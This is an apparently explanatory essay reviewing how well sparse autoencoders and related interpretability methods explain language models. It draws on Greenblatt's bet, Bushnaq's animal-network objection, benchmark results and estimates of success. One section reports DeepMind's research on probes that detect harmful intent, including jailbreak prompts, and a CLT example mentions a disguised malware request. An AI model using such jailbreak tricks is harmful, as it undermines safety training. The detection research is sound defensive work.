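Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, raised this objection in the comments on the 2023 dialogue by Greenblatt and colleagues. Nanda had asked him to imagine an SAE with 16 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, with half of those features interpretable. Nanda thought this would be clear evidence of superposition, because there would be eight times as many meaningful directions as dimensions. Bushnaq, who considered superposition a confused concept, replied with an imaginary network that draws any animal on request. Its first thirty layers summarise the request in fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and its next thirty layers use those numbers to draw the animal.

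The drawing layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. Given the right values for the fifty numbers, they would draw a unicorn even if the training data contained none. But Bushnaq guessed that an SAE trained on these layers would find features for "giraffe" and "elephant", and that a larger one would add "fat giraffe". These features describe the requests correctly, but understanding how the network draws requires studying the fifty numbers.

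The SAE's training loss could cause this. Suppose the fifty variables have directions at right angles, and a giraffe has strength 1 on each. With one feature per variable, the feature strengths sum to 50. A single feature in the direction of the giraffe's activation reconstructs it just as well with a strength of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.1$, so the sparsity penalty is about seven times smaller. TopK creates a similar pressure, because the giraffe feature takes up one of the $k$ places instead of fifty.

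Bushnaq argued that good variables for computing are usually not sparse. Temperature and volume are useful for describing a gas because any value of one can occur with any value of the other. Features for single animals are partly redundant, since knowing that a request is for a giraffe normally tells you that it isn't for an elephant.

The animal features could still do well on Greenblatt's test. Someone who reads "draw me a giraffe" can predict that the "giraffe" feature is active, and the SAE's decoder supplies all fifty numbers. But with 1,000 animals and 20 words per label, the explanation takes 20,000 words, while labels for the fifty variables take 1,000. The explanation would also fail on a request for a giraffe with an elephant's ears. Bushnaq's objection is therefore more about an explanation's length and what people learn from it than about its score on familiar inputs.

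### Many tasks, few at a time

A commenter called nostalgebraist found the critique thought-provoking but doubted that it applied to language models. The animal network does the same task for every input, whereas a language model can do a huge number of tasks but does roughly one at a time. Giving every task its own variables would require separate dimensions for the height of an animal, the mood of a Latin verb and the politics of a newspaper columnist, all at once. The model doesn't have enough dimensions for this and doesn't need them, because nearly all combinations of these variables are nonsense. It can reuse the same dimensions for different tasks, so the variables are sparse across tasks even if they are dense within each one.

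On this view, an SAE with a limited dictionary is less likely to use a separate feature for every animal. Suppose there are 100,000 tasks, and the SAE can represent each with either 50 reusable variables or 1,000 specific cases. Covering all the tasks would take 5 million features with variables or 100 million with cases. A dictionary of 16 million features, like the one Gao and colleagues trained for GPT-4, could hold all the variables but not all the cases.

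The protection weakens as dictionaries grow. An SAE with 100 million features could list every case. Researchers have good reason to build bigger SAEs, because they leave a smaller reconstruction error, but the added features may include more that the model doesn't compute with.

### Networks with random weights

Sam Marks proposed a partial test of Bushnaq's objection. If an SAE finds good-looking features in a network whose weights are random, those features must come from the data, because the network has learned nothing. Marks and two colleagues had tried this on the MLPs of Pythia-70M, and the features from the trained network looked much better than those from the random one. Most features in the random network were active on more than 10% of tokens with no obvious pattern, and the most interesting ones responded to a single token, such as "man". When the team kept the trained embeddings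 (the network's input vectors for tokens), some features responded to a few related tokens, such as "make", "makes" and "making".

Adam Jermyn, who worked on *Towards Monosemanticity*, said Anthropic had also found that features were much less interpretable after randomising a network. But Greenblatt remembered the automated scores in that experiment being similar with and without random weights, possibly because single-token features are so easy to explain.

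*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found the same problem with the scores. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. As a control, they also gave the trained models a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. They scored machine-written labels for 100 features from each SAE. For the largest model, labels for the trained and random versions scored about the same, while labels for the control scored close to chance.

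Although the scores were similar, most features in the random networks were active on one or a few tokens, such as "Fest" or "trainers". Features in the later layers of the trained networks were active on a wider range of tokens, and some of these broader features still had accurate labels.

Part of the explanation may be that text is already sparse. If an input is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

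$$Wx = (WD)z$$

Even a random layer can turn a sum of a few directions into another sum of equally few directions, which preserves the structure that a sparse autoencoder is trained to find. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make activations look sparser, but they didn't determine which effect mattered more.

The informal experiments and the 2025 study are compatible because they measured different things. Marks and Jermyn judged features by how interesting or interpretable they looked, while the 2025 study used an average score, which rewards an accurate label even for a trivial feature. Model size also matters. Heap and colleagues found a bigger gap between trained and random versions for small models than for large ones. Their SAEs had 64 times as many features as the activations had entries, or about 33,000 for Pythia-70M and 262,000 for the largest model.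 Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so only the larger SAE had room for a separate feature for each token. Heap's team also used the residual stream, which carries each token's embedding forward through the layers, whereas Marks's team studied MLPs.

These results show that a high average labelling score is weak evidence that people have explained anything the model learned. They don't show that SAEs fail on trained models, and Heap and colleagues explicitly reject that conclusion. A random network is less likely to score well on Greenblatt's measure, because it predicts text very badly with or without an SAE. But the measure doesn't address Bushnaq's objection, since his animal network is fully trained and would still produce a "giraffe" feature.

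### Defects in the dictionary

Even if an SAE finds concepts the model uses, it may divide them in ways that make them harder to explain. As the dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several narrower ones. In one of Bushnaq's examples, a "bush" feature becomes separate features for checkerberry and honeyberry bushes because they differ in size. Splitting makes the full explanation longer, since every new feature needs a label that distinguishes it from the others. Confusing these narrower features may reduce accuracy only slightly. If two of them have strength 1 and directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9, predicting the wrong one gives a squared error of 0.2, compared with 1 for predicting neither.

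Absorption does more to make labels misleading. Suppose an SAE has features for "pig" and "mammal". Both should be active on a text about pigs, but the SAE can use just the "pig" feature by adding the mammal direction to it. The "mammal" feature then responds to every mammal except pigs. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that could be active on 95% of such words and fail on an arbitrary 5%. Someone given the label "starts with S" would predict that the feature is active on those words too, and so add a direction that another feature already supplies. To prevent this, the explanation has to list the exceptions. If 3,000 tokens start with S, that adds 150 tokens to a label of three or four words.

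Researchers also start SAE training from random weights, so two runs may give different dictionaries for the same model. One run might separate conifers by species and another by height. Marks matched each feature with the closest direction in the other run's dictionary and reported an average similarity above 0.95. Some features could still match poorly, since the average would be 0.95 if 90% matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of only 0.5. Paulo and Belrose's 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. The bet needs only one good dictionary, so differences between runs needn't make an explanation longer or less accurate. But they make it harder to claim that the features are the model's own, and labels for features that don't recur can't be reused for the next SAE.

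A dictionary of fixed directions is also an awkward way to describe a curved surface. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a point on a circle, so that 23:00 is close to 01:00. If only one feature may be active at a time, eight evenly spaced features leave 5% of the squared length unexplained on average, and 24 features leave 0.6%. A person could describe the same circle exactly in one sentence, using two coordinates. The number of features needed to cover a surface rises quickly with its number of dimensions. Halving the unexplained share takes about 1.4 times as many features on a circle, twice as many on a two-dimensional surface, and 32 times as many on a ten-dimensional one. Allowing more features to be active at once reduces the number needed, but then each label describes a coordinate, such as "closeness to noon", and a reader has to predict that coordinate's value accurately.

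### What the benchmark measured

*SAEBench*, a benchmark by Karvonen and colleagues, tests for several of these defects. The team trained SAEs with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. One test checks whether editing a few features can change a model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan without changing its answer that Parisians speak French. Another uses a classifier that is meant to recognise professions but also relies on gender. The researchers set roughly 20 gender-related features to zero and measure how much the classifier's accuracy on professions improves.

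Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a nested dictionary, did best on five of the eight measures in Gemma. Nested designs beat the others by 30–40% on absorption and the gender test. But at the same number of active features, Matryoshka SAEs preserved the model's predictions slightly less well than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs, so a researcher who chose an SAE by reconstruction alone would have rejected the design with the cleaner features.

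Larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had better labels, but for nearly every design except Matryoshka, they also had more absorption and separated concepts less well. Karvonen and colleagues suspected that feature splitting caused these worse results. This is consistent with the worry that larger dictionaries lead SAEs to learn the wrong features. But the team trained every SAE on the same amount of data, and the larger ones may have needed more.

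Having fewer active features often improved interpretability, but two of the tests of separation gave better results with more than 400. Karvonen and colleagues recommended 50 to 150 as a compromise. If each label is 20 words long, describing one activation with 150 active features takes 3,000 words.

The benchmark doesn't show which design would do best in the bet. Matryoshka SAEs have a slightly larger reconstruction error, but their labels might predict feature strengths better. Repeating Paulo and Belrose's substitution experiment with both designs would show which effect is larger. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs may also depend on the model, since they did not outperform the others on the gender test in Pythia-160M.

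### Detecting harmful requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a more practical task, detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training). They expected a classifier based on a few SAE features to generalise well because it would be less able to pick up accidental clues. They compared it with an ordinary linear probe trained on the full activations.

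The training set had 4,046 examples. To make the final test harder, the team built a set of 3,850 examples from other sources. It included jailbreaks that were not in the training set and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as an instruction to list synonyms for the key words in a dangerous prompt.

| Classifier | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on full activations | Almost perfect, including on new jailbreaks |
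| One SAE feature | Could not fit the training data |
| About 20 SAE features | Good on familiar types of prompt, clearly worse on new ones |
| SAE features after extra training on chats | Closed about half the gap to the linear probe |
| Linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction | Significantly worse than the full-activation probe on new prompts |

The small sets of features may have failed for at least two reasons. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the linear probe succeeds by combining many concepts. Or the model may have the concept, but the SAE missed it. The result from the probe on the SAE's reconstruction is more directly relevant to the bet, because that probe could use every feature at once. It suggests that the SAE discarded information about harmful intent.

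SAEs did help the team in one way, by quickly revealing that harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before making the comparison, which may have helped the linear probe. But simpler methods might have found the differences too. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines matched SAEs at finding misleading clues and poor data. SAE probes sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of other probes didn't consistently improve the collection's performance.

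Smith and colleagues concluded that SAEs were unlikely to transform interpretability, though they still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious behaviour. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat ordinary methods. This was one reason the team changed direction.

### Was it a fair test?

Marks disagreed about what the experiment showed. He thought that even a perfect SAE, with nothing missing and every feature understandable, might not produce probes that generalise better. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers improve when they depend on only a few concepts, and he had seen no strong reason to expect that. He thought a fairer test would use a method in which people read the labels and decide which features a classifier may use.

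A researcher on the DeepMind side replied that the team's conclusion also rested on other failed applications and on known defects such as absorption and missing concepts. The researcher would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than the linear probe, but took the large gap as a sign that they hadn't found the right concepts. Marks agreed that poor reconstruction and blurry features counted against SAEs. When ordinary methods did better, he thought this was often evidence against the usefulness of interpretability in general.

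The kind of test Marks prefers has run into the same difficulty. His team used people's judgement of SAE features to remove a gender clue from a profession classifier without gender labels. Others later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would work on harder problems, though he still thought the approach made sense when researchers can't collect the data to separate two concepts.

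A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about Kantamneni's study, also objected that using one layer for every task was unfair to SAEs, because a concept might need only a few features in another layer. An ordinary probe, the commenter argued, can cope better with a badly chosen layer because it uses the whole activation. In the post, the researchers accepted that work on a more ambitious vision of SAEs could still be reasonable, but said this was different from believing that current SAEs are great.

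A more favourable result comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. They studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". From earlier work, they knew that the model relies on the two names and their order. They calculated a reference direction for each value by averaging activations. For example, the direction for Mary as the recipient is

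$$u_{\text{Mary}} = \text{average activation when Mary is the recipient} - \text{overall average}$$

Makelov and colleagues then tested whether using SAE features could change a name inside the model as effectively as using these directions. Some newer SAE designs, trained on sentences from the task, did about as well. So SAEs can find pieces that the model uses, at least when the right variables are names that are either present or absent. The animal network is a much harder case because its variables can take any value and all matter at once. Even in the simpler name task, the team saw SAEs split what seemed to be a single concept into many features.

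Smith and colleagues also listed promising uses of SAEs in auditing models, removing concepts from image generators and suggesting hypotheses about labelled text. None of these requires an SAE to capture nearly everything in an activation, so success in them would be weak evidence that SAEs can yield short explanations that recover most of a component's training compute.

### Messy models or weak methods?

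A better set of pieces may exist. John Wentworth wanted researchers to look for a small set of variables that almost completely determines what happens next. In the animal network, someone who knows the fifty numbers can predict the drawing without knowing how the user worded the request. Wentworth thought finding such variables would be valuable even before anyone understood the drawing process, because it rules out so many other influences. He accepted 99% as a reasonable everyday standard for "almost completely", and he wanted researchers whose methods fell short to keep investigating the remainder until they reached 99%.

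Rohin Shah replied that interpretability researchers were already looking for small sets of parts, and that investigating the remainder had not been enough. He suspected that models are simply messy, while Wentworth blamed the methods. Bushnaq's example gives Wentworth some support, since it shows how a tidy network could look complicated through an SAE. Some defects also come from the method, since Matryoshka SAEs reduced them with a fairly small change to training.

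Testing methods on realistic networks built around a known, compact set of variables could separate the two explanations. If a method can't recover those variables to the 99% standard, the method is at fault, because a short explanation exists. Heap and colleagues did a very simple version of this test with artificial data that packed 512 sparse properties into 256 dimensions. With suitable settings, SAEs recovered the original directions almost perfectly. SAEs therefore work when their assumptions hold, so their large errors on real models suggest that real activations have some other structure. That structure could be messy, as Shah suspects, or tidy in a way that SAEs can't represent.

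Researchers could also track how many parts successive methods need to explain the same behaviour at 99%. A fall from 40,000 parts to 4,000 and then to 400 would favour Wentworth's view. If very different methods all needed about 40,000, Shah's view would look more likely, especially if the same methods had succeeded on the networks with known variables.

A single short explanation that reached 99% would prove Shah wrong about that model, but one could still exist however many methods failed to find it.

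## Do other bottom-up methods come closer?

If SAEs are the wrong tool, a different bottom-up method might produce short, accurate explanations. Greenblatt might still win his bet, but such a result would weaken his wider doubt about the goal. The main alternatives are transcoders, parameter decomposition and weight-sparse transformers. Researchers have not yet shown that any of them can recover 75% of a model's training compute with parts that people have explained, so nobody has had to decide which ones count as mild tweaks to SAEs.

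### Transcoders

A transcoder has an encoder and decoder like an SAE's but replaces a whole MLP, which makes it much easier to calculate how one feature affects another. Each active feature adds a fixed direction to the residual stream, and the score of each feature in a later layer depends on the stream's dot product with another fixed direction. If the dot product of the two directions is 0.5 and the earlier feature has strength 2, it adds 1.0 to the later feature's score on any text, ignoring normalisation. Between SAE features, the effect would pass through the MLP's nonlinear function, so it would depend on what else was active.

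Anthropic's Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), which covers every MLP in a model at once. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For layer $\ell$, with $x^{\ell}$ as the residual stream and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ as the reconstructed MLP output:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

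JumpReLU sets every score below a threshold to zero. As in an SAE, training reduces the squared error while a penalty keeps most features inactive. A CLT is arguably more than a small change to an SAE, because it can skip steps that the model itself takes. In an example about capital cities, the average path from the input to the answer had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The shorter path is easier to read, but it may hide features in the model that strengthen each other from layer to layer.

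The team replaced all the MLPs with the CLT and left the attention heads unchanged. They tested this replacement model on prompts where the original had predicted the next token correctly, but with less than 80% confidence. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same correct token on 50% of the prompts. It would probably agree more often on all text, since the team had excluded the easy tokens. This agreement rate can't be converted into training compute, which depends on the probabilities of all the true next tokens, not on which token ranks first.

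The CLT left 11.5% of the MLP outputs unexplained on a normalised scale, with 88 features active at each token. A 30-million-feature CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, left 21.7% unexplained, with 235 features active at each token. At 20 words per label, describing those 235 features takes 4,700 words for each token.

### Attribution graphs

Because the replacement model is often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues correct it before they study a prompt. They build an attribution graph, a diagram of how features affect each other and the next token, in four steps:

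1. Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention patterns and the scales it uses for normalisation.
2. Run the replacement model with those patterns and scales fixed. At every layer and token, add back the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction.
3. Calculate the effect of each active feature on later features and on the predicted token.
4. Remove the features and connections with little influence on that token.

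The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original, but this is no evidence that the features explain the model's performance. Even if the CLT produced only zeros, the output would still match, because the correction would supply every MLP output in full. In the graph, the corrections appear as error nodes, which have no inputs and no labels. In one example, 61% of the influence on the answer led back through features to the words of the prompt, and the other 39% started at error nodes. On a disguised request for malicious software, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show why the model refused.

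Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. The team could usually remove nine tenths of the nodes and lose about 20% of the behaviour explained. The figures below show this trade-off for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym. The score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features still in the graph.

| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
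|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Labels for 236 nodes take about 4,700 words and explain the choice of one token in one text. To make graphs readable, the researchers group similar features by hand, which they admit probably loses information. They looked for a general feature for saying "during" on twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with that word. No feature was active on all twelve, and features became more specialised as the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) grew.

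With arithmetic, the researchers had a rare chance to check their labels exactly, because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and they could chart where each feature was active on all of them. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses one set of features to work out the last digit and another to estimate the size of the sum, then combines the two to get 95. When the researchers reversed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. Reversing the features for a final 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92.

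The charts showed that Ameisen and colleagues had mislabelled many features when they worked from ordinary text. For example, they had taken a feature for "6 + 9" to mean "the sum ends in 5". Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, ten give a sum that ends in 5, and only two of those are 6 and 9 in either order. If the feature is active on both, someone using the wrong label would predict eight false activations along with the two real ones. There is no such check for text about less orderly subjects, and Ameisen and colleagues say their labels are typically much too coarse to explain exactly when a feature is active.

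The graphs also don't explain why attention heads attend where they do. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not that a head found it by attending to the word after the earlier "Aunt". Researchers had explained this kind of induction years earlier, so the new method does worse than the old one in this case.

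The team tested whether the features work as the graph implies by changing some of them in both the corrected model and the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the differences then grew from layer to layer. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for popular open models, says the graphs only "partially" show a model's steps.

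### Splitting the weights

A transcoder could reproduce an MLP's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. Parameter decomposition avoids this problem by splitting up the network's own weights. It differs substantially from an SAE, though Sharkey told AXRP host Daniel Filan that the two have many parallels. Both are designed to give a description that uses as few objects as possible, but parameter decomposition describes the computation itself.

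The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long list of numbers and writes it as a sum of components. The components should have three properties:

- They are faithful if they add up to the original weights.
- They are minimal if the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
- They are simple if each uses as little computational machinery as possible. Sharkey's team measured this by rank, the number of independent directions that a matrix reads and writes.

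If the components didn't have to be simple, a single component containing the whole network would be a perfect solution. In each training step, the algorithm runs the network and estimates how much each component influenced the output. It then runs the network again with only the most influential components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's.

Every component is as large as the network itself, so this takes far too much memory for a real language model. The method was also very sensitive to its settings. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, introduced a more practical version and tested it on slightly larger toy models. It splits each weight matrix $W$ into pieces of rank one:

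$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{T}$$

Each piece reads the direction $v_c$ and writes the direction $u_c$. A separate network estimates how important each piece is on a given input, from 0 to 1. Training then turns the unimportant pieces down by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. The amounts are random because two pieces may cancel each other. If one adds 3 to a score and the other subtracts 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3.

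### A whole language model in pieces

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to a complete language model with 67 million parameters. It decomposed all 24 weight matrices in the model's four layers, leaving out only the embeddings. It also made the test harsher by using an algorithm to search for the most damaging ways to turn down unimportant pieces. The decomposition used almost 10,000 pieces, of which an average of 205 were important at each token.

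They also reported the training compute recovered, by finding the point in the model's own training at which it had the same loss.

| What runs | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

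The 82% is above Greenblatt's threshold, but it measures only how closely the pieces add up to the original weights, so an exact copy of the network would score 100%. The 8–12% from running only the important pieces is more relevant. OpenAI's SAE for GPT-4 recovered about as much, but it replaced activations at a single place. Here the researchers simplified every layer at once, which is much closer to the whole-model case that Greenblatt asked about.

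The comparison is still rough. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The same rise in loss also corresponds to less lost compute for a small model than for a large one. In the earlier worked example, a rise of 0.23 nats would leave only 2% of the training compute. The test also used no written explanations. The pieces kept their exact weights, and the network that chose the important ones could see the model's activations in every layer.

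The pieces have some advantages over transcoder features. When given eight times as much room, the method still used only 6,500 to 7,000 pieces, while transcoders filled most of the extra space with narrower features. The pieces also cover attention. One pair makes the model attend to recent tokens through several heads at once, which is easy to miss when studying each head separately.

When the researchers replaced all four MLPs, the pieces also damaged the model less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. But this advantage disappeared when they trained and tested both methods on a range of objectives. After excluding pieces with an importance below 0.1, the researchers found the rest about as easy to interpret as features from ordinary transcoders.

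Labels for 10,000 pieces, at 20 words each, would be about as long as *Moby-Dick*. That is short for a description of a whole model, although this model is tiny by current standards. The pieces contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million in the matrices they came from, so a description that includes those numbers may be no shorter than the network.

Bushnaq and colleagues show how misleading a very short explanation can be. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. They found six pieces that, running alone, raise this to 90%. Some carry the idea of a female person forward from "princess", and others respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. One of the six is active on female names but also in scientific text. But when the search algorithm chose which of the other pieces to turn up or down, the probability of "her" fell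 below 0.05%. To keep it at 44% under the same search, the researchers needed 150 pieces, and they did not try to explain them all.

Even 150 pieces don't give an explanation that could replace the model, because nobody could calculate the output from the graph alone. The graph records how strongly each piece influenced others on this sentence. The decomposition is also fragile. If the search algorithm runs long enough, it finds combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that completely change the model's predictions.

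### Larger models

Larger networks are much harder to decompose if the only training signal comes from the final output. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) train the pieces of a matrix to reproduce that matrix's output, and tie each piece to a feature of the model's activations. They applied this method to one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen-3-8B.

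On the Gemma matrix, a language model saw four texts on which one piece was active and one on which a different piece was active. It spotted the odd one out 62% of the time, compared with 20% for the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, which is no better than chance. These are much bigger models, but one matrix is a tiny part of each. Cao and colleagues also dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or harmful effects. Their main tests measure how understandable and distinct the pieces are and how well they support editing, not how much training compute they recover.

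Cao and colleagues define parameter decomposition so that a transcoder is a special case of it, which also makes the bet harder to judge. If a judge accepts transcoders as a tweak to SAEs, it becomes difficult to say which methods no longer count as tweaks.

### Training a model to be readable

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights set to zero, rather than trying to explain an ordinary network. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. After each training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights in every matrix and sets the rest to zero. It keeps all the weights at first, then gradually fewer. Each neuron ends up with only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept across many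 neurons.

The team wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a piece of text in code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it, replacing everything else in the model with its average activation. They usually required a loss of 0.15, which means a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same overall ability.

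The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections. It works in three steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron becomes positive on an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another becomes positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the other neuron's signal from there to the end of the text.
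3. A positive signal makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single mark more likely.

A person could carry out this procedure by hand. Removing the circuit from the full model also badly damages its performance on the task, so the model does depend on it. But the circuit accounts for only nine of the 41 connections between the main components and the rest of the network.

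Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list should dilute the average and a stray bracket in a comment should raise it. Both kinds of input caused the full model to make mistakes. Few explanations of language models have passed a test like this, in which people use the explanation to predict mistakes on new kinds of input. But the circuit's components have 283 connections, and the simplified explanation uses four of them.

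Each circuit took a researcher about a day. Greenblatt did not object to labour, but these sparse models are not realistic in his sense. They need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability. If that ratio holds at every size, a sparse model trained with the same compute as an ordinary one would perform like an ordinary model trained with 0.1–1% of that compute.

Widening a model without adding nonzero weights made it both more capable and easier to interpret. But the team found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They expect circuits for complex behaviour to be extremely large even if the method scales well, and they accept that more capable models may work in ways that can't be described simply.

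To explain an ordinary model that already exists, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it. At every layer, "bridges" convert the activations of one model into those of the other. Training requires the conversions to be accurate and mixtures of the two models to predict the same tokens as the ordinary one. In a test with four-layer models, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and converted the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model then became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that end in a colon had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary, but researchers could use the mixed models to measure compute recovered by replacing one layer at a time with its sparse counterpart and seeing how much the loss rises.

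### How the methods compare

| Method | What it splits | Model | Performance kept | Length | Can people say what the parts do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | Activations at one place | GPT-4 | About 10% of training compute | 16 million features | Often, but many features have no single theme |
| Transcoder | One MLP's computation | Pythia-160M | 25% of compute; 10–15% with written explanations | 32,768 features, 32 active per token | Labels too imprecise to replace the features |
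| Cross-layer transcoder | All MLPs | 18-layer model; also Claude 3.5 Haiku | Same top token on 50% of selected prompts (18-layer model) | Often hundreds of nodes for one prediction | Roughly, after grouping by hand |
| Parameter decomposition | All weight matrices except embeddings | 67 million parameters | 8–12% of compute with important pieces only | About 10,000 pieces, 205 per token | Often, but not how they combine |
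| Parameter decomposition tied to features | One weight matrix | Qwen-3-8B | Main tests don't measure it | 36,864 pieces, 32 per token | Often, by automated tests |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Nothing; training makes it sparse | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | About 86% probability of the right answer on simple tasks | 12 nodes for one task | Yes, for the simplest tasks |

Of these results, only the transcoder figure of 10–15% comes from a model that ran on written explanations. Pieces from parameter decomposition might do better on the same test, because false positives should matter less. A piece of the weights left on by mistake usually does little harm, because it was also on in the original model.

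Researchers could therefore have one language model label the 10,000 pieces and a second predict, from the labels and the text, which pieces matter at each token. They would have to limit how many pieces the second model can keep, because keeping them all would recover 82% of the compute without using the labels.

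## How likely is success, before and after AI automates the research?

In April 2024 Greenblatt put the chance that bottom-up interpretability fully achieves its ambitious goals at about 5% before AI massively speeds up the research, and at perhaps 10% before humans are obsolete. He gave no separate estimate for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), and one can't be derived from these figures. A different method might succeed completely while SAEs fail, or slightly improved SAEs might recover 75% of the training compute and still leave too much unexplained to count as full success. He still thought the ambitious work was a decent bet overall, and that it might make smaller contributions along the way.

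### Inventing a method and applying it

Greenblatt qualified the 5% in a footnote, saying that the speed-up he had in mind was to "the research labor, not the interpretability labor". Research labour is finding a method that works, and interpretability labour is applying it to a particular model, for example by writing and checking millions of labels. He would count it as success if people knew how to do all the interpretability labour once powerful AI systems exist.

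If researchers found a method in 2027 that took a billion hours of careful explaining per model, and had good reason to think future AI systems could put in those hours, Greenblatt would count this as success before the speed-up, even though nobody had yet explained a whole model. His 5% therefore reflects doubt that anyone will find a method worth applying at that scale, not a shortage of people to write labels. To show they had found one, researchers would presumably have to explain a random sample of a model's parts to the required standard, which is close to what he asked for in the bet.

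### Why the later period adds so little

If the 10% includes the 5%, as the wording suggests, the period after the speed-up adds only five percentage points. Given failure in the earlier period, the chance of success in the later one is

$$\frac{0.10 - 0.05}{1 - 0.05} \approx 5.3\%$$

That seems low for a time when AI would be doing research many times faster than people do now. Greenblatt didn't explain the figure, but the reason may be that the later period is short. Suppose the earlier period lasts eight years and each year of ordinary research has the same chance of success, about 0.64%. Reaching 5.3% in the later period would then take 8.4 years' worth of ordinary research, or ten months at ten times the normal speed. If the fast period lasted three years, the chance of success would be about 17% within it and about 22% across both periods.

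Alternatively, more labour might not solve the problem. Suppose there is only a 15% chance that any method can do the job. If one can, people have a one-in-three chance of finding it before the speed-up, and if they fail, AI systems have a one-in-two chance of finding it. This also gives 5% before the speed-up and 10% in total, but now the total can never exceed 15%, however long the fast period lasts. Greenblatt saw no clear reason to think the goal impossible, so his estimate probably reflects the shortness of the fast period more than the chance that no method works. The difference matters for policy because slowing AI development would raise the odds a lot if the main obstacle is too little time, but only a little if it is that no method works.

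The research might also run short of computing power. In a July 2025 discussion with Wiblin, Nanda expected AI to make thinking and coding plentiful, leaving compute as the main constraint. He thought this would give interpretability an advantage, since most of its experiments don't require training a language model. This holds for most current projects but less so for ambitious ones, because Anthropic's researchers expected that finding every feature with their methods would take much more compute than training the model itself.

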